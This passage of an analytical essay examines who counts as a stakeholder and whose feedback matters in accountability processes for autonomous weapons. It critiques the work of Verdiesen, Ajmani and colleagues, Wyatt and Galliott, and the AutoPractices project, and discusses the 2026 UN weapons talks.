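The loop uses the first four types of accountability. It excludes social accountability because that is not a formal process and the public cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions.

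These positions are compatible, since a villager could give evidence to an audit committee, which would then do the judging. But several of Verdiesen's other choices make this unlikely. Verdiesen counts feedback as relevant only if it concerns whether the weapon complied with criteria set before deployment, and leaves out complaints and suggestions because they come from users or customers. The loop also relies on advanced information technology, on the grounds that the people giving feedback have access to it, although the World Bank framework also lists community meetings and local radio.

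In the worked example, the weapon attacks three people after identifying one of them with only 97% confidence. Verdiesen names the stakeholders as the Ministry of Defence, the audit committee and the industry that supplied the weapon and its software. The list does not include the dead people's relatives, who may be the only ones who know whether the third person really belonged to the opposing group.

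Excluding the public because it cannot impose sanctions also fits the loop's purpose poorly. Sanctions matter for holding someone to account, but the loop is meant to pass on lessons, and a witness can supply a lesson without being able to punish anyone. Even for accountability, requiring the power to sanction is stricter than Bovens's standard, which accepts informal consequences.

The dissertation contains a better solution, because it counts ombudsmen among the administrative forums. Relatives could make a formal complaint to an ombudsman, who would have to investigate and reply. They could also complain that the criteria themselves were wrong. The country that used the weapon would have to accept complaints from foreigners, which is probably the hardest part politically.

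### Who counts as a stakeholder

Anyone who wants to invite the affected people needs a rule for deciding who they are. Value sensitive design defines a stakeholder very broadly, as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) test this definition on software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a convicted person will reoffend. They keep the software the same, change one person's role, and check whether the definition gives a sensible result.

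A judge counts as a stakeholder, as expected, because judges use the software. The owner of a for-profit prison also counts, because the owner earns more if the software overestimates risk and more people go to prison. Ajmani and colleagues consider it absurd that designers should have to value the prison owner's perspective, so they conclude that the definition is too broad.

The definition is also too narrow. They imagine an alien legitimately elected by the people of Earth to make their laws. The alien lives light years away, never uses the software and cannot be affected by it. The definition therefore excludes the alien, although an elected legislator surely has some claim to be heard about how courts sentence people. An ordinary legislator would be a less clear example, because one could argue that the software affects them through their voters.

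Ajmani and colleagues then try two repairs. The first limits stakeholders to people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner. They argue that it includes the alien, but that argument is shaky because an election gives the alien authority over the software, which doesn't mean the software owes the alien anything. The second keeps the broad definition but gives priority to marginalised groups, a principle they take from critical race theory. The prison owner remains a stakeholder, but a previously convicted person from a racial minority takes precedence if the two disagree.

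Under the first repair, a weapons manufacturer might well count as a legitimate stakeholder because it has a contract with the ministry. Yet it is the closest equivalent of the prison owner, since it earns more if armies use more weapons. Villagers have no contract, so they must rely on a moral obligation. The obvious one is the duty not to kill them, but Ajmani and colleagues say that basic obligations owed to everybody, such as protecting human rights, do not make the prison owner a legitimate stakeholder. If such obligations never count, the villagers don't qualify either.

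A better rule would count a basic obligation whenever the system threatens to breach it. The sentencing software does not threaten the prison owner's rights, but a weapon over a village threatens the villagers' lives. The rule would also cover enemy combatants to some extent, because the law of war forbids killing those who have surrendered. Somebody should therefore represent people who are surrendering when designers decide what the weapon must recognise, though an army would not have to let its enemies design its weapons.

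The second repair is more useful for automated driving, where most affected people can take part and the difficulty is deciding whom to prioritise. If a taxi company wants short stops and a wheelchair user needs time to board, the rule favours the wheelchair user. It gives less guidance when two marginalised groups disagree, such as blind pedestrians who want louder vehicles and poorer residents of a busy road who want quieter ones.

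Researchers can use thought experiments to decide whom to interview, but Ajmani and colleagues say they cannot replace the interviews by imagining what stakeholders would think. The Delft questionnaire came close to doing this by having experts rate an overtaking manoeuvre as if they were the cyclist.

### One value in several countries

Even when the right people are consulted in one country, their answers may not hold in another. Wyatt and Galliott (2021), in *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives*, object that a single list of values for autonomous weapons hides such differences. Two countries can both commit to accountability and then build quite different systems to achieve it.

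The evidence comes from a survey of 48 scholars and policymakers, nearly all living in the Asia-Pacific region, out of about 132 contacted. Ten respondents were from Australia, ten from the United States and 20 from member states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The respondents read a scenario in which an autonomous system, working within its manufacturer's specifications, makes an error and attacks a civilian vehicle. They then ranked who should bear responsibility, with options ranging from the manufacturer to the lawyers who had reviewed the weapon.

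Respondents most often named the manufacturer (56.7%), the designers (56.3%) and the commander who had ordered the system into use (47%) among the three most responsible parties. The differences between national groups were larger. No Australian respondent ranked the commander first, and about two thirds of the Indonesians and Singaporeans ranked the commander in the top three. Politicians were ranked in the top three by 67% of Indonesians and 75% of Singaporeans, but by 30% of Australians.

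Wyatt and Galliott infer that an Australian design team would probably focus on quality control and technical standards, while an Indonesian team would probably focus on training commanders and on military legal procedures. Both teams could truthfully say they had designed for accountability.

The sample is too small to support conclusions about national cultures. With 20 people spread over several ASEAN countries, 75% of Singaporeans could be three people out of four. Many respondents also seem to have skipped the question, since the detailed percentages, such as 14.7%, 20.6% and 23.5%, correspond to five, seven and eight people out of 34. If 34 people answered, the manufacturer and the designers tied with 19 each, and the commander had 16. Three quarters of the respondents had doctorates, so their answers may be a poor guide to how soldiers or villagers in their countries think. Wyatt and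 Galliott chose scholars and policymakers partly because armed forces rarely authorise researchers to interview their members, especially across several countries.

A larger poll they cite is better evidence of national differences. The polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries and asked those who opposed lethal autonomous weapons why. Among opponents in Australia, 65% said the weapons would be unaccountable, compared with 36% in the United States. The two countries are allies with a common language, so differences with other countries could easily be larger.

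The objection is stronger against a list of values than against a value hierarchy, which has a separate layer for norms. Australians who blame the manufacturer and Indonesians who blame the commander may share the value that somebody must answer for the dead civilians, but hold different norms about who that should be. Wyatt and Galliott themselves consider the possibility that the answers reflect different product liability laws rather than different understandings of accountability.

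The researchers propose that industry and professional bodies should promote broad common values, while designers work to varying standards that reflect their own culture and their users' expectations. For a weapon, this leaves out the most important people, those it is used against. If one country designs a drone, another buys it and a third is bombed, the proposal covers only the first two. The research received funding from the Australian Department of Defence, a possible buyer of such weapons.

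The respondents weren't keen on outside scrutiny either. When they ranked six factors that would make military use of autonomous systems transparent, 41% put openness to oversight by non-governmental organisations fifth. Only Australians and one Belgian put it first or second. Experts as well as governments may therefore resist wider participation.

### Attempts to widen participation

Verdiesen and Dignum suggest holding online value deliberations before the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. People from all over the world could then contribute without travelling. But they would need an internet connection, as Verdiesen and Dignum note, and people in a war zone are among the least likely to have a reliable one. They would also need interpreters, and some would need assurance that nobody could trace their comments. A local organisation might reach more of them by recording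 interviews, but participants could then not respond to each other.

AutoPractices, a project led from the University of Southern Denmark and funded by the European Research Council, has already collected views more widely than the Dutch panels did. It set out to develop a toolkit for keeping people in control of military AI. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) presents an intermediate result based on an online survey and interviews. By July 2025 the project had 47 participants: lawyers, current and former military personnel, engineers, academics, and people from industry and civil society.

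All eight survey questions were open-ended, so participants could raise concerns that the researchers had not listed. One question asked for up to three activities that would ensure responsibility and accountability from a system's first plans to its retirement. Several answers amount to norms, for example that armies should specify who is responsible for activating a system, setting its parameters and ending its use, and should keep records that trace decisions to particular people. One participant wanted risk assessments to cover indirect and long-term harm, including to the natural environment.

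The project includes a wider range of regions and professions, but it selected everyone for their expertise. "Bottom up" here means starting from the practices of people who build, buy, use and study these systems, instead of from agreements between states. The recommended feedback loops run between developers and "end-users", a term that covers operators and commanders but not people under the drone.

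It is also hard to check how diverse the group was. Nadibaidze reports participants from every continent except Antarctica, which would be true even if 42 of the 47 were European and the other five continents had one person each. The project publishes no breakdown because participants might not agree with the researchers' categories. That is considerate, but the researchers could have asked participants to describe themselves and published the totals. The map of practices doesn't show how many people proposed each one, so a recommendation may come from most of the group or from a single person.

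Such input could have the most effect at the United Nations talks. In November 2026, governments had a chance to move those talks forward when they met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. According to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), a dispute over observer rights disrupted the opening day, and Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda. The dispute shows that governments negotiate over who may attend, though it was not necessarily about ordinary people, since observers at such conferences can be states and international bodies as well as campaign groups.

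The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

Outsiders have had some access to these talks for years. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch have both made statements to the expert group that meets under the convention. But governments make the decisions, a few of them can hold up the rest, and no delegation has to explain why it ignored a statement.

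The two further years of talks leave time for the online sessions that Verdiesen and Dignum proposed. Governments could also act by themselves. The Dutch delegation to the expert group included Verdiesen, a researcher, and could include a survivor of a drone strike in the same way.
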